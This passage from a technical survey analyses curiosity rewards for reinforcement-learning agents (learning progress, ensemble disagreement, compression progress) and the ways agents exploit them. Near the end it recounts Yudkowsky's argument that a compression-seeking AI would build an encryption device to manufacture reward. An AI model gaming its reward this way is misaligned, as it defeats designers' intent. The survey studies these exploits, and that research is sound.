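| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Distillation, pixels as input | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The agent with the critic network also learned fastest. Its error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for distillation on position and 34,400 for one-step progress. The critic has an easier task than the predictor because it outputs one number per cell instead of 200 pixels. By step 400, its estimate for the noisy half was within 5% of the true value.

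Time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the ranking. Late in training, the lookup-table agent and the one-step agent spent almost the same share of their time there, but their final errors were far apart. The grid is a small test with only five runs per method, and random movement does well on it because there are no walls.

### Learning Progress Monitoring: subtracting from the expected error

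Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, also adds a second network, but this one estimates what the error used to be:

1. The predictor makes a forecast, and the agent measures the logarithm of its mean squared error before training on the new observation.
2. The agent stores the observation, the action and this error in a short queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiments.
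3. At regular intervals, the predictor trains on past transitions and the error model trains on the queue. The errors in the queue come from the predictor as it was before this update.
4. From then on, the reward is the error model's estimate minus the updated predictor's error on each new observation.

If the predictor has improved, its error is lower than the error model's prediction, and the reward is positive. On coin flips, the old and new errors are the same on average, so the rewards should cancel out. The method avoids the bias Graves and colleagues described because it uses observations the predictor hasn't trained on yet.

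Hou and colleagues call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. Information gain here measures how far new data shift the probabilities that the agent assigns to different models of the environment. They prove that

reward ≥ information gain / c

for a positive constant c, and that, under a further technical condition, one is zero exactly when the other is. This is weaker than a monotone relationship, because an experience with less information gain could still have a higher reward. For exploits, the bound also points the wrong way. It guarantees that informative experiences earn reward, whereas ruling out exploits would require a guarantee that uninformative ones earn little. The proof also assumes a simple form of noise and measures the improved model on the data used to fit it, while the algorithm measures it on new observations.

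The experiments are more direct evidence. The first used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for the two cases were similar from the start, and both reached zero after about 150 training steps. With Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, they took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed until then, which would have drawn an agent to the noise. A method that rewards distance from remembered states never stopped giving higher rewards for the random digits.

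The second experiment used the three-room 3D maze, which has 2,176 places to visit. The Learning Progress Monitoring agent reached 1,434 of them with a wall of static in the middle room and 1,340 when doing nothing triggered random photographs, the best results in both conditions. Without noise, the distance-based method came first with 1,276, and the reported average implies about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring. The tradeoff for resisting noise was clearer in the MountainCar driving task. Learning Progress Monitoring covered 67% of the space with noise, more than any other method, but without noise it covered 77%, less than four of the six alternatives.

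On Atari games, Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. When Hou and colleagues added noise that the agent could trigger, the method's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and barely changed in Ms. Pac-Man. Another method had the best score in Space Invaders without the noise, but its score fell to zero with it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the intrinsic reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped when it entered a new area after about 20 million steps.

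### What a limited predictor cannot see

A limited predictor's final error includes both noise and whatever the predictor will never learn, so subtracting that error removes both from the reward. Subtracting the variance in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method has the same effect, because the network fits that variance to the average squared error, whatever caused the error. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of the predictor, because it directs the agent towards what that predictor can learn.

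The table shows the result for the four displays, assuming the agent knows the final error exactly, starts with no idea which symbol comes next, and hasn't opened the drawer. All figures are in bits per look.

| Display | Final error, weak predictor | Reward, weak predictor | Final error, strong predictor | Reward, strong predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (constant) | 0 | 8, falling to 0 | 0 | 8, falling to 0 |
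| B (hidden rule) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8, falling to 0 |
| C (coin flips) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| D (pseudorandom) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

With raw prediction error as the reward, display B kept producing reward indefinitely when the predictor was weak. With learning progress as the reward, B produces none when the predictor is weak, so the agent treats it as noise. A stronger predictor makes B rewarding for a while. Extra capacity therefore lets more things earn reward, although the reward from each fixed pattern runs out.

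This causes a problem if someone replaces the predictor with a larger one partway through training and keeps the old critic. The critic would still estimate a final error of 8 bits for B, so the agent would have no reason to look at B, and the critic would get no new data to correct its estimate. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the opposite mistake corrects itself, because if the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps going back, and each visit improves the estimate.

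Something similar can happen with a predictor that is strong enough but must see B many times before it improves at all. Until then, its error on B stays close to 8 bits, and a critic trained on those errors will learn to treat B as noise. The critic's speed, which helped on the grid, would then be a disadvantage.

### Learnable but useless variety

Subtracting noise doesn't remove the reward for learning useless patterns. Suppose display B switched to a new rule every 200 looks. If the strong predictor needed 128 looks to learn each rule, the agent could earn up to about 1,000 bits from each one, indefinitely. Its policy could be as simple as the one in Schmidhuber's example, where the agent keeps opening red boxes. A larger predictor can learn more kinds of rule, so more kinds would produce reward. A faster one would learn each rule sooner, but the agent could still collect reward from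 the next.

Whether this is an exploit depends on what the designer wants. The agent is learning true rules about the display, but this becomes an exploit if the old rules never return and give the agent no information about the rest of its environment.

Learning Progress Monitoring could also reward trivial progress. Because it uses the logarithm of the error, reducing an error from 0.002 to 0.001 earns as much reward as reducing it from 2 to 1. An agent could in principle keep earning reward from display A while its forecasts improved by ever smaller amounts. In the MNIST experiment, however, the reward for the repeated 0 faded to zero.

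This exploit has so far been argued for but not demonstrated, and the experiments above could hardly have revealed it. On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, learning any cell in the learnable half counts as success. The drifting sources in Linke and colleagues' test always give the agent more to learn, but tracking them is its task.

### Forgetting and relearning

An agent could also earn reward repeatedly for the same knowledge if its predictor forgets. For example, an agent might watch two displays with different hidden rules, using a predictor that can hold only one rule at a time. Learning the first rule lowers the error on that display from 8 bits to 0, which earns a total of 8 bits of reward. Learning the second rule earns another 8 bits but erases the first rule. The agent can then relearn the first rule for 8 more bits, and can keep alternating between the displays forever.

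This works because one-step progress doesn't count changes in error on the display the agent isn't watching. Kim and colleagues start from a formula that avoids this by measuring the change in error on a fixed set of test cases. If both displays are in that set, learning one rule adds 8 bits of reward and forgetting the other subtracts 8. The total reward can never exceed the agent's initial error. But an agent in an unknown environment has no such test set, and checking it at every step would take a lot of computation. Their practical version therefore assumes that training on an observation changes the error only on that observation, which is false when the predictor forgets.

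Bhaskara and Wang's full sum over the agent's history also counts forgetting as a loss, and their shorter formula includes that loss in the error at the end of training. But the critic learns from errors measured right after the predictor has trained on the current observation, before it can forget what it learned. The critic may therefore predict a low final error on both displays, in which case the agent would be rewarded again whenever it returned to one of them.

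Learning Progress Monitoring might do better. If the error model still predicts the earlier, low error on the first display, a high error on the agent's return gives a negative reward, which offsets the reward for relearning. But the error model trains on a short queue of recent errors, so it may have forgotten the low error too.

Some measures of learning progress would make the problem worse. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), methods that use learning progress to choose training tasks favour the ones on which performance has changed most, whether for better or worse. This sends the agent back to practise tasks it is getting worse at. But a reward based on the size of this change would reward the agent for forgetting as well as for relearning.

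A predictor with enough capacity for both rules would end the cycle between these two displays, but an environment with more rules than it could hold would allow a new cycle. A predictor that learned faster with the same capacity would shorten each cycle and increase the reward per step.

Support for this exploit also comes only from an argument. Bhaskara and Wang warn that one-step progress gives the agent no reason to protect what its predictor has already learned. They don't measure forgetting separately or report an agent that cycled in this way.

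### Lucky drops in error

Bhaskara and Wang measured the effect of unreliable one-step rewards. On their grid, the one-step agent spent only 14.6% of its early training in the learnable half and ended with a higher error than an agent moving at random. They explain that a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell, including the noisy ones, so the agent's exploration was scattered.

Luck may be only part of the explanation. They measured both errors on the observation that the predictor had just trained on, so the bias that Graves and colleagues described should have made the average reward for noise positive. They also replaced negative rewards with zero, which keeps unlucky results from cancelling lucky ones. In the coin example with a second flip, this would change the average reward from −0.0025 to about +0.024. The experiment didn't include a version with a second sample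 or one that kept negative rewards, so it can't show how much each effect contributed.

The critic reduced the problem on this grid by averaging over many updates, but this doesn't remove the bias. If a much faster predictor memorised each pattern of coin flips in one training step, the error after the update would be close to zero. The critic would then learn to predict almost no final error for the noisy half, and the reward would revert to raw prediction error. Learning Progress Monitoring avoids this because it measures the error before the predictor can memorise the observation.

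## Ensemble disagreement as reward: how it shrinks as models grow

Measures of learning progress compare a predictor with an older or estimated version of itself. An agent can also train several predictors side by side and compare their forecasts. After plenty of data, they should all forecast the same thing. With little data, each forecast depends heavily on the predictor's random starting weights and on the examples it happened to see, so the forecasts differ. Query by committee, an older method, uses such differences to choose which examples a person should label next. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, turned them into a curiosity reward:

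reward = average over members of ‖member's forecast − average forecast‖²

An ensemble is a group of predictors, called its members. Pathak and colleagues use five. Each member starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some transitions appear several times in a sample and others not at all.

If the five members forecast the brightness of a pixel as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the reward, which is the variance of the forecasts, is 0.04. If all five forecast 0.5, the reward is zero, whatever the pixel's actual brightness.

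The disagreement reward doesn't depend on the real outcome, so the agent can compute it for an action before taking it. Pathak and colleagues also tried a reward based on how much the ensemble members' errors differed, and it did significantly worse. Two members that forecast 0 and 1 for an outcome of 0.5 are equally wrong, so the error-based reward would be zero even though they disagree.

### Disagreement about imagined futures

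An agent that computes its reward only after reaching a place learns to go back to what used to be new. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, avoid this with an agent called Plan2Explore, which looks for disagreement in futures it has only imagined:

1. A world model trains on all the experience so far. It compresses each image into a short internal state and predicts how that state changes with the agent's actions.
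2. Five small networks learn to predict the features of the next image from the current state and action.
3. The policy trains on sequences that the world model generates, with the variance of the five forecasts as its reward.
4. The agent runs the policy in the real environment, adds the results to its data and starts again.

The policy can therefore practise on many imagined sequences for each real one. Sekar and colleagues derive the reward as an approximation to information gain, assuming that every member's forecast is a bell curve of the same fixed width. As a result, the reward measures only disagreement about the average outcome. Once the members agree on the average, the agent gets no reward for learning how widely outcomes vary around it.

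### Why coin flips stop paying

A predictor trained on squared error does best by predicting the average outcome. On display C, that average is 1/2 for every bit, and with enough data every ensemble member will learn to predict it. Their predictions then all miss the next flip by the same amount and in the same direction, so the members don't disagree.

If each member averages its own resample of the n flips seen so far, the variance between members is about 1/(4n) per bit. That is 0.025 after 10 flips and 0.00025 after 1,000, while the squared prediction error stays near 0.25. The disagreement rewards add up to about 1.9 over the first 1,000 flips and 3.6 over the first million, compared with about 250 and 250,000 for raw prediction error. Pathak and colleagues saw the same contrast in a test with handwritten digits, where the disagreement reward for unpredictable digits fell almost to zero.

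Pathak and colleagues say the members converge "given enough samples", but how many is enough depends on the predictor. Suppose each member trains on different coin flips and, as in the earlier example of learning progress, moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest flip. The forecasts never settle, and the variance between them levels off at about 0.013. If they move halfway each time, it levels off at about 0.083. An ensemble that learns faster in this sense therefore gives a larger permanent reward for noise.

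Disagreement also takes longer to shrink when the members have more inputs. On a screen of 200 random pixels, a member that predicts the next image from the current one has to learn that none of the 200 pixels helps. For linear predictors with plenty of data, the variance is about 200/(4n) for each predicted pixel, so the members need 200 times as many looks to agree as closely as they would on one of C's bits. Until then, the members fit different chance patterns, and the agent earns reward for their disagreement.

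*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) proves that its agent's reducible uncertainty converges to zero when the agent models the environment with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each forecast. The proof assumes that these ranges are well calibrated, so that with high probability the true value everywhere lies within a known multiple of the stated uncertainty. The result covers only situations that some available policy can reach. Ensembles of neural networks have no such guarantee of calibration.

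### Disagreement among larger and larger language models

The most detailed measurements of how disagreement changes with size come from language models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from an exact split:

average error of a member = disagreement + shared error

Error here means surprisal in excess of a perfect predictor's. The members' average error is the sum of their disagreement and their shared error. To separate the two, average the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescale the result to sum to one, which gives a combined forecast. The disagreement is how much lower the combined forecast's surprisal is than the members' average, and the shared error is the combined forecast's error. If all the members were identical, combining them would change nothing, so all their error would be shared.

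Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured ensemble disagreement in 72 comparisons of public models with 7 million to 671 billion parameters, using web text collected in August 2026. For Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, they compared versions of the same model that developers had trained with different random seeds. For Qwen, they paired models of similar size from two generations. They also trained small models that predict text one byte at a time.

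Disagreement fell as a power of model size, with exponents between −0.08 and −0.20. The shared error fell faster in every family. The table shows the fitted exponents, without their minus signs, and how much of each kind of error would remain in a model a thousand times larger.

| Family | Disagreement exponent | Shared-error exponent | Disagreement left | Shared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
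| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 25% | 14% |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 0.162 | 0.240 | 33% | 19% |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 0.152 | 0.256 | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen, dense models | 0.118 | 0.276 | 44% | 15% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 25% | 11% |
| Byte-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 57% | 31% |

For Qwen, the thousandfold increase multiplies disagreement by 1000^−0.118 ≈ 0.44 and shared error by 1000^−0.276 ≈ 0.15. Suppose disagreement made up a tenth of the original error, which is typical of the families trained with different seeds. Of every 100 units of error, the 10 units of disagreement would shrink to about 4.4 and the 90 units of shared error to about 13.4. Disagreement would then make up about a quarter of the error, up from a tenth, but the other three quarters would still be undetectable from disagreement.

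These figures are extrapolations. The Qwen pairs cover only a 27-fold range of sizes, and their members differ in more than their random seeds. The exponents for shared error, unlike those for disagreement, also depend on an estimate of the lowest possible surprisal, which nobody knows exactly.

### What this would mean for a curious agent

These models predict text from a fixed collection, whereas a curious agent chooses its own data, so applying the results to exploration is an inference. If they carry over, the disagreement reward would shrink slowly as the ensemble grows. Dividing the reward by a running estimate of its scale, as Burda and colleagues do, would cancel that reduction. Exploration would then depend on where the remaining disagreement is.

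Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models grow, ensemble disagreement falls most slowly on the words that are hardest to predict, so those words make up a growing share of the total. They sorted words by how uncertain a separate model was about them, which doesn't separate real randomness from difficulty. An agent with larger models in its ensemble might therefore spend more of its time on the least predictable parts of its environment, including some where nothing remains to be learned.

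More data may not remove the disagreement either. In the byte-level models, it changed little once training had passed about 25 bytes per parameter. This doesn't contradict the coin-flip calculation, because there the members only have to estimate one average. Members that learn a whole language can converge to slightly different solutions and stay different with more training. If an agent's predictors did the same, some of its reward would not fade with experience, and the policy could keep exploiting it.

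Disagreement within a large ensemble can still distinguish unfamiliar material from familiar material. In these results, it could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web text.

Training one very large model and splitting it into several near the end costs less than training five from scratch, but it removes much of their disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement that separate runs would have. Extrapolating from their fit, they estimate a loss of about 82% if only the last tenth of training is separate. LoRA adapters, which are small trainable add-ons to one finished model, reduce disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The shared training leaves the members with the same mistakes, and the agent would earn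 no reward for investigating them.

Ensemble disagreement shrinks as models grow, and adding an incentive to disagree during training doesn't solve this. The incentive raised disagreement at every model size tested, but mostly by making the individual ensemble members worse, so the combined forecast improved little. A curious agent would collect the extra reward without having more to learn.

### Collapse in wide networks

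Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, also found that disagreement shrinks in larger models, and proposed a reason. Kirsch took 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, sorted them into groups, and averaged the predictions within each group. Kirsch then showed the groups photographs of house numbers, which none of the classifiers had trained on. Larger groups disagreed with each other less.

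Averaging explains this result. The average of M independent predictions has 1/M of the variance of a single one, so large groups of classifiers give nearly the same average prediction even if their members disagree. The total disagreement among the classifiers is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them, and larger groups shift more of it from between groups to within them.

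Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network does something similar internally, because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then selected ten subsets of a single wide network's weights, choosing them to be accurate but different from one another. These ten smaller networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide ones. Kirsch acknowledges that this result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

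A reward can shrink without becoming a worse guide. In the digit experiment, disagreement fell on both digits and clothing as the networks grew wider, but it separated the two slightly better.

Kirsch also argues that infinitely wide networks end up making identical predictions whatever their starting weights, so disagreement vanishes completely. But in Zanger and colleagues' analysis of the same limit, the random starting function still affects outputs on inputs unlike the training data, both in distillation and in an ensemble. The two results are compatible only if the networks start with nearly the same outputs, for example close to zero. Otherwise, even infinitely wide networks can disagree about a room the agent has never entered.

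### Agreement without knowledge

Ensemble members can agree perfectly without knowing the answer. Young proves this with a noisy version of the hidden-bit example from the first section. As before, all the training data come from location 0, where observations are coin flips unrelated to the hidden bit, and the task is to forecast an observation at location 1. But an observation there now matches the hidden bit only 90% of the time.

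The best forecast is 1/2, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Someone who knew the hidden bit would still have 0.325 nats of uncertainty because of the 10% noise. The difference, 0.368 nats, comes from not knowing the bit.

Only observations at location 1 can reduce this uncertainty, but they do so quickly. Young proves that at most 0.6^k nats remain after k of them, so ten leave at most about 0.006 nats. An agent that rarely goes there learns much more slowly. If only one in 1,000 of its observations comes from location 1, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after almost 800 observations.

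Young then considers predictors trained on many such worlds, each with its own hidden bit. In every world, the predictor sees data from location 0 and forecasts location 1. A forecast of 1/2 has the lowest average surprisal across the worlds, so every well-trained ensemble member learns to give it. Their disagreement goes to zero even though the 0.368 nats of ignorance remain.

In an ensemble that represented this ignorance correctly, about half the members would assign probability 0.9 to a 1 and the rest would assign 0.1, giving a disagreement of 0.368 nats. But each of those members would have a worse average score than one that assigned 1/2, so ordinary training removes the differences that the reward depends on.

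Young measured disagreement in ensembles of eight small networks. It was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training, although the correct value was 0.368 nats throughout.

The theorem assumes that the predictor can represent the best forecast and that training finds it. A larger or better-trained predictor comes closer to meeting these conditions, which makes this failure more likely. A curious agent would then lose the reward for visiting location 1 before ever going there.

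### Reward from random starting weights

Most curious agents train in a single world, where their predictors have no data at all about location 1. The members' forecasts there then depend on their random starting weights. Young works out the size of this effect for linear predictors that have more weights than training examples and fit those examples exactly:

disagreement at x = α² × ‖the part of x that the training inputs don't cover‖²

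The designer chooses α, the standard deviation of the random starting weights. If the true weights were also random, with standard deviation τ, replacing α² with τ² in the disagreement formula would give the correct uncertainty. The reward is proportional to α², so doubling α quadruples it without changing what the agent knows. In tests with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, measured disagreement differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%.

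Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not the agent's ignorance is somewhat too strong for exploration. The second factor in the formula is a sensible guide, because it is zero for inputs that the data already cover and large for unfamiliar ones. Changing α multiplies the curiosity reward by the same amount everywhere, so it changes how that reward compares with the task reward but not which places get the most curiosity reward.

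In this linear example, the reward also runs out. Each observation in a new direction removes one direction of disagreement, so 40 more would reduce the disagreement to zero everywhere. The agent would keep getting reward from its predictors' random starting weights only if unfamiliar inputs kept arriving. Static can supply them, since it keeps producing new images and a neural network has many more ways than a linear model to treat each one differently.

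### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

Shared errors also appear in world models built for robots. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained an ensemble of three predictors, which use features from a fixed image network, for a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They then changed the simulation partway through and compared the ensemble's disagreement with its error in predicting the block's position one step later.

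When the floor became slippery and the block kept sliding, the error rose to 2.79 times its previous level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous level. When an outside shove moved the block, the error at that step rose 11-fold and disagreement didn't change. Two steps later, when the predictors' input fully showed the displaced block, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its usual level. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

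Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the predictors' failure to use the evidence in past images of how the block had responded to being pushed, which is what reveals a slippery floor. The predictors had learned to do without this evidence, and they receive the pusher's speed directly as an input. Because all three members had the same flaw, they made the same error, and Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble of the same design to do better.

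The experiment didn't use the predictors' disagreement as a reward, so it doesn't show what a curious agent would do. But an agent rewarded for that disagreement would initially earn more by switching a lamp on and off than by finding a slippery patch of floor. The reward for the lamp should fade once the ensemble members have seen enough of both kinds of lighting. More experience of the slippery patch would help the members only if they began to use the evidence they had been ignoring.

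Disagreement ranked the predictors' errors fairly well one step ahead, with a correlation of 0.56, but little better than chance over long imagined sequences. This bears on Plan2Explore's method, which uses imagined sequences. Khan and Šiljak also cite work by Berger and colleagues on recurrent world models, the type that Plan2Explore uses. In these models, imagined sequences tend to drift towards familiar states, so disagreement shrinks while the real error grows.

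### Exploits and blind spots

A disagreement reward can fail in two opposite ways. The agent can exploit it when the ensemble members keep disagreeing about something from which the agent learns nothing. The agent can also have a blind spot where the members agree on a wrong or uninformed forecast, because it earns no reward there and so has no reason to investigate. The table applies this distinction to the four displays, for members that train on everything the agent has seen but haven't seen the seed in the drawer.

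| Display | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A (constant) | Soon reaches zero | The agent learns the symbol and leaves |
| B (hidden rule), weak members | Fades as all settle on 1/256 per symbol | Blind spot: the rule stays unlearned |
| B (hidden rule), strong members | Lasts until all have learned the rule | The agent usually learns the rule and leaves |
| C (coin flips) | Fades as data accumulate | A short exploit, or a lasting one if the members keep chasing recent flips |
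| D (pseudorandom) | Same as on C | Blind spot: nothing on the screen points to the drawer |

The strong ensemble members can still fail to learn B's rule. If they all assign equal probabilities to the possible outcomes before any of them starts to learn the rule, their disagreement disappears and the agent leaves too early, as can also happen when the reward is learning progress.

Random starting weights and fast learning from noisy data cause exploits, and the remedy is more data, slower updates or longer training. Blind spots are caused by limited capacity, ignored evidence and a shared training history. Larger models can remove the blind spots caused by limited capacity, as they do on display B. But longer training also makes the ensemble members' predictions more alike, even where they should differ, so a remedy for exploits can create new blind spots.

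The drawer beside display D shows both failures. Ensemble members trained on many similar rooms, each with a different seed, would all give every possible seed the same probability, so they would agree and the agent would earn nothing for opening the drawer. Members trained only in this room would have no data about the drawer, so their forecasts would differ because of their starting weights. That disagreement could lead the agent to open the drawer and find the seed, but it would give the same reward for a drawer full of meaningless digits.

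## Compression progress as reward: hidden seeds and limited computing time

Ensemble disagreement gives the same reward for a drawer that holds D's seed as for one full of meaningless digits. A reward for compression progress distinguishes them, because the seed lets the agent shorten its record of everything it has already seen on D, and meaningless digits don't. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out the principle. The agent stores its whole history of observations and actions, and it has a compressor, a program that can reproduce this history exactly. The cost of a compressor is its length in bits, including any data stored inside it. When the agent finds a better compressor, it receives

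reward = cost of the history with the old compressor − cost of the same history with the new one

A predictor provides most of what is needed to compress data. Standard coding methods store an event in about as many bits as its surprisal, so better predictions make the record shorter. Schmidhuber gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that greatly shortens the description of many observations of falling apples.

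This reward differs from one-step learning progress in two ways. It depends on the whole history, not only the latest observation, so the agent loses as much reward by forgetting an old rule as it gains by relearning it. It also counts the length of the predictor. Memorising coin flips could yield one-step progress forever, but it yields no reward here because the bits moved from the record into the predictor still have to be stored.

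Comparing two compressors on a lifetime of data takes a long time, so Schmidhuber lets the compressor run in parallel with the policy and deliver the reward whenever a comparison finishes. He acknowledges that this delay may heavily burden the policy's learning algorithm. A larger, slower predictor would lengthen the delay. If the reward for learning B's rule arrived while the agent was watching C, a simple policy might learn to watch C.

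### Why noise and known patterns earn nothing

On display A, the compressor soon needs only the symbol and the number of looks, so it can save nothing more. On display C, 1,000 looks produce 8,000 coin flips, which almost certainly can't be described much more briefly. Finzi and colleagues explain why with a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so the probability that a program can save c bits or more on a random string is less than 2^−c. The chance of saving even 20 bits on those 8,000 flips is below one in a million.

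Over the agent's lifetime, most of the terms in the sum of these rewards cancel, much as they do in Bhaskara and Wang's method. If we leave out the length of the program the agent started with, what remains is

total reward = bits needed to store each observation on arrival − bits needed for the whole record at the end

On C, both terms are 8,000 after 1,000 looks, so the total is zero. On B, the agent needs 8 bits per symbol until it learns the rule and almost none afterwards. Its total reward is the number of bits it used for symbols before it learned the rule, minus the length of the rule. The formula rewards the agent for data that looked random at first but turned out to have a short description.

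### Rayhawk's seed

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, reports a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk that takes advantage of this:

1. Someone picks a random seed of n bits and leaves it where the agent can read it but hasn't yet done so.
2. A good pseudorandom generator stretches the seed into 2^n bits. The agent records them, and because its computing time is limited, it finds no pattern and needs about 2^n bits of storage.
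3. The agent reads the seed. It can now replace the recorded sequence with the seed and the generator's program, which together take only on the order of n bits.

With a 20-bit seed, the record shrinks by about a million bits, and with a 30-bit seed by about a billion. The gain can be arbitrarily large, but, as Looks remarks, most people would find such progress very uninteresting.

Display D works the same way. After 1,000 looks, the agent has 8,000 bits that it can't compress. Once it opens the drawer, it can compress them to the 256-bit seed plus a short program. The digits in the drawer are also an observation, so the old compressor needs 8,256 bits for the full history. The reward is therefore 8,000 bits minus the length of the generator's program, which is subtracted only once.

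The next table applies the formula for total reward to 1,000 looks at each display. The figures are for a compressor that already includes the general form of B's rule and D's generator, and they leave out a few bits of bookkeeping. B's rule is the 16-bit generator described earlier, whose two constants and starting number together take 48 bits.

| Display | Bits on arrival | Bits at the end | Total reward |
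|---|---|---|---|
| A, learned after 3 looks | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| B, weak predictor | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| B, rule learned after 128 looks | 1,024 | 48 | 976 |
| C | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| D, drawer never opened | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| D, drawer opened first | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| D, drawer opened last | 8,256 | 256 | 8,000 |

The last two rows differ only in the order of events. In both, the agent ends up with the same seed, the same 1,000 symbols and the same ability to predict D. If it opens the drawer first, it can predict every later symbol on arrival, so there are no bits left to save. Finzi and colleagues point out that order makes no difference to the usual measures of information, Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs the data). Order does matter to an observer with limited computing time, because computing the sequence from the seed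 is easy but recovering the seed from the sequence is infeasible.

The agent had little reason to open the drawer when its reward was raw prediction error. Compression progress makes the drawer the most rewarding thing in the room, but the agent does best to put off opening it. How long it waits depends on how far ahead the policy plans. If the agent discounts future reward by a factor γ per look, opening the drawer after t looks is worth about 8t × γ^t bits at the start, which is highest when t is close to 1/(1 − γ). An agent with γ = 0.99 would wait about 100 looks, and one with γ = 0.999 about 1,000.

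Looks also discusses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value. People and many animals discount this way. An agent that did so would open the drawer almost immediately. After two looks, opening it now is worth 16 bits, while waiting for one more look would give 24 bits at half value, or 12. A short-sighted policy therefore gets little from this exploit, even if the predictor could support a much larger reward.

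Opening the drawer once teaches the agent something, since it can predict D from then on. The exploit becomes clear if D switches to a new seed after each reading. The agent can then watch for 1,000 looks, open the drawer, collect 8,000 bits and start again, even though learning one seed doesn't help it predict the next. This policy is about as simple as the one for opening Schmidhuber's red boxes.

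An agent with a more capable policy might be able to build a display like D instead of having to find one. In *AI Alignment*, a transcript published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an exchange with Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber had proposed better compression of environmental data as a goal for AI, because science and art both involve it. Yudkowsky objected that an AI would maximise this by building a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key. A stream that had looked random could then be reduced to a simple one, such as an unbroken run of 1s.

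Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a designer who lists the behaviours a goal will encourage may miss the one that maximises it, because a capable agent searches more options than the designer can. A less capable agent would suffice in Rayhawk's example, because the environment already contains the sequence and the seed, and the policy only has to visit them in the order that yields the reward.

### Three ways of charging for running time

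Whether reading the seed earns the agent any reward depends on how the agent scores its compressor. Looks first considers an agent that counts only program length, not running time. This agent doesn't need to read the seed, because it can use a program that stores a short piece of the sequence, tries every possible seed until one reproduces that piece, and then prints the rest. The program is only about n bits long, since the search adds running time but hardly any length. Reading the seed wouldn't make the program any shorter, so the exploit disappears.

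Schmidhuber also offers a measure that takes time into account:

cost = program length + log₂(running time)

Halving the running time then counts the same as saving one bit. Looks estimates that trying every n-bit seed takes on the order of n × 2^n steps, whose logarithm is n + log₂ n. Knowing the seed makes this search unnecessary and saves at most about log₂ n bits. For a 30-bit seed, that is about 5 bits, compared with a billion bits for an agent that can't search at all.

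This saving is small only because Rayhawk's sequence is so long. Printing 2^n bits takes at least 2^n steps even with the seed, so the search makes the program only about n times slower. D's sequence is much shorter than 2^256 bits, so the seed saves more. A program that searches for D's seed has to store about 256 bits of output and run for more than 2^256 steps, for a total of roughly 520 bits once running time is counted. A program given the seed stores 256 bits and finishes within some tens of thousands of steps, for a total of about 270. The seed therefore saves about 250 bits, far less than 8,000 but about as much as the agent could earn from 31 looks at a learnable display.

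Both calculations also give the agent credit for a program it could never run. The third case is a real agent, which has limited time and has to run a compressor to check that it works. At a billion billion seeds per second, trying all of D's possible seeds would take more than 10^51 years. Without the drawer, the agent's best usable compressor stores all 8,000 bits, so reading the seed earns the full reward. Looks notes that the compression progress principle is intended for agents with this limitation.

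Rayhawk's own numbers are less favourable to the exploit than D's. An agent that can record a billion bits can probably also test a billion 30-bit seeds, since each test needs only a few dozen bits of the sequence. A seed is safe from search only if it is too long for the agent to test every possible value, however long the sequence is.

As the predictor gets stronger, the reward for D's seed therefore rises and then falls. Opening the drawer earns nothing when the predictor is too weak to run the generator, and 8,000 bits once it is strong enough to do so. The reward returns to zero only when the predictor can search all the seeds. Progress towards that point is slow, because a predictor that computes a thousand times faster can search seeds only about 10 bits longer. Adding two symbols to the seed can cancel that advantage.

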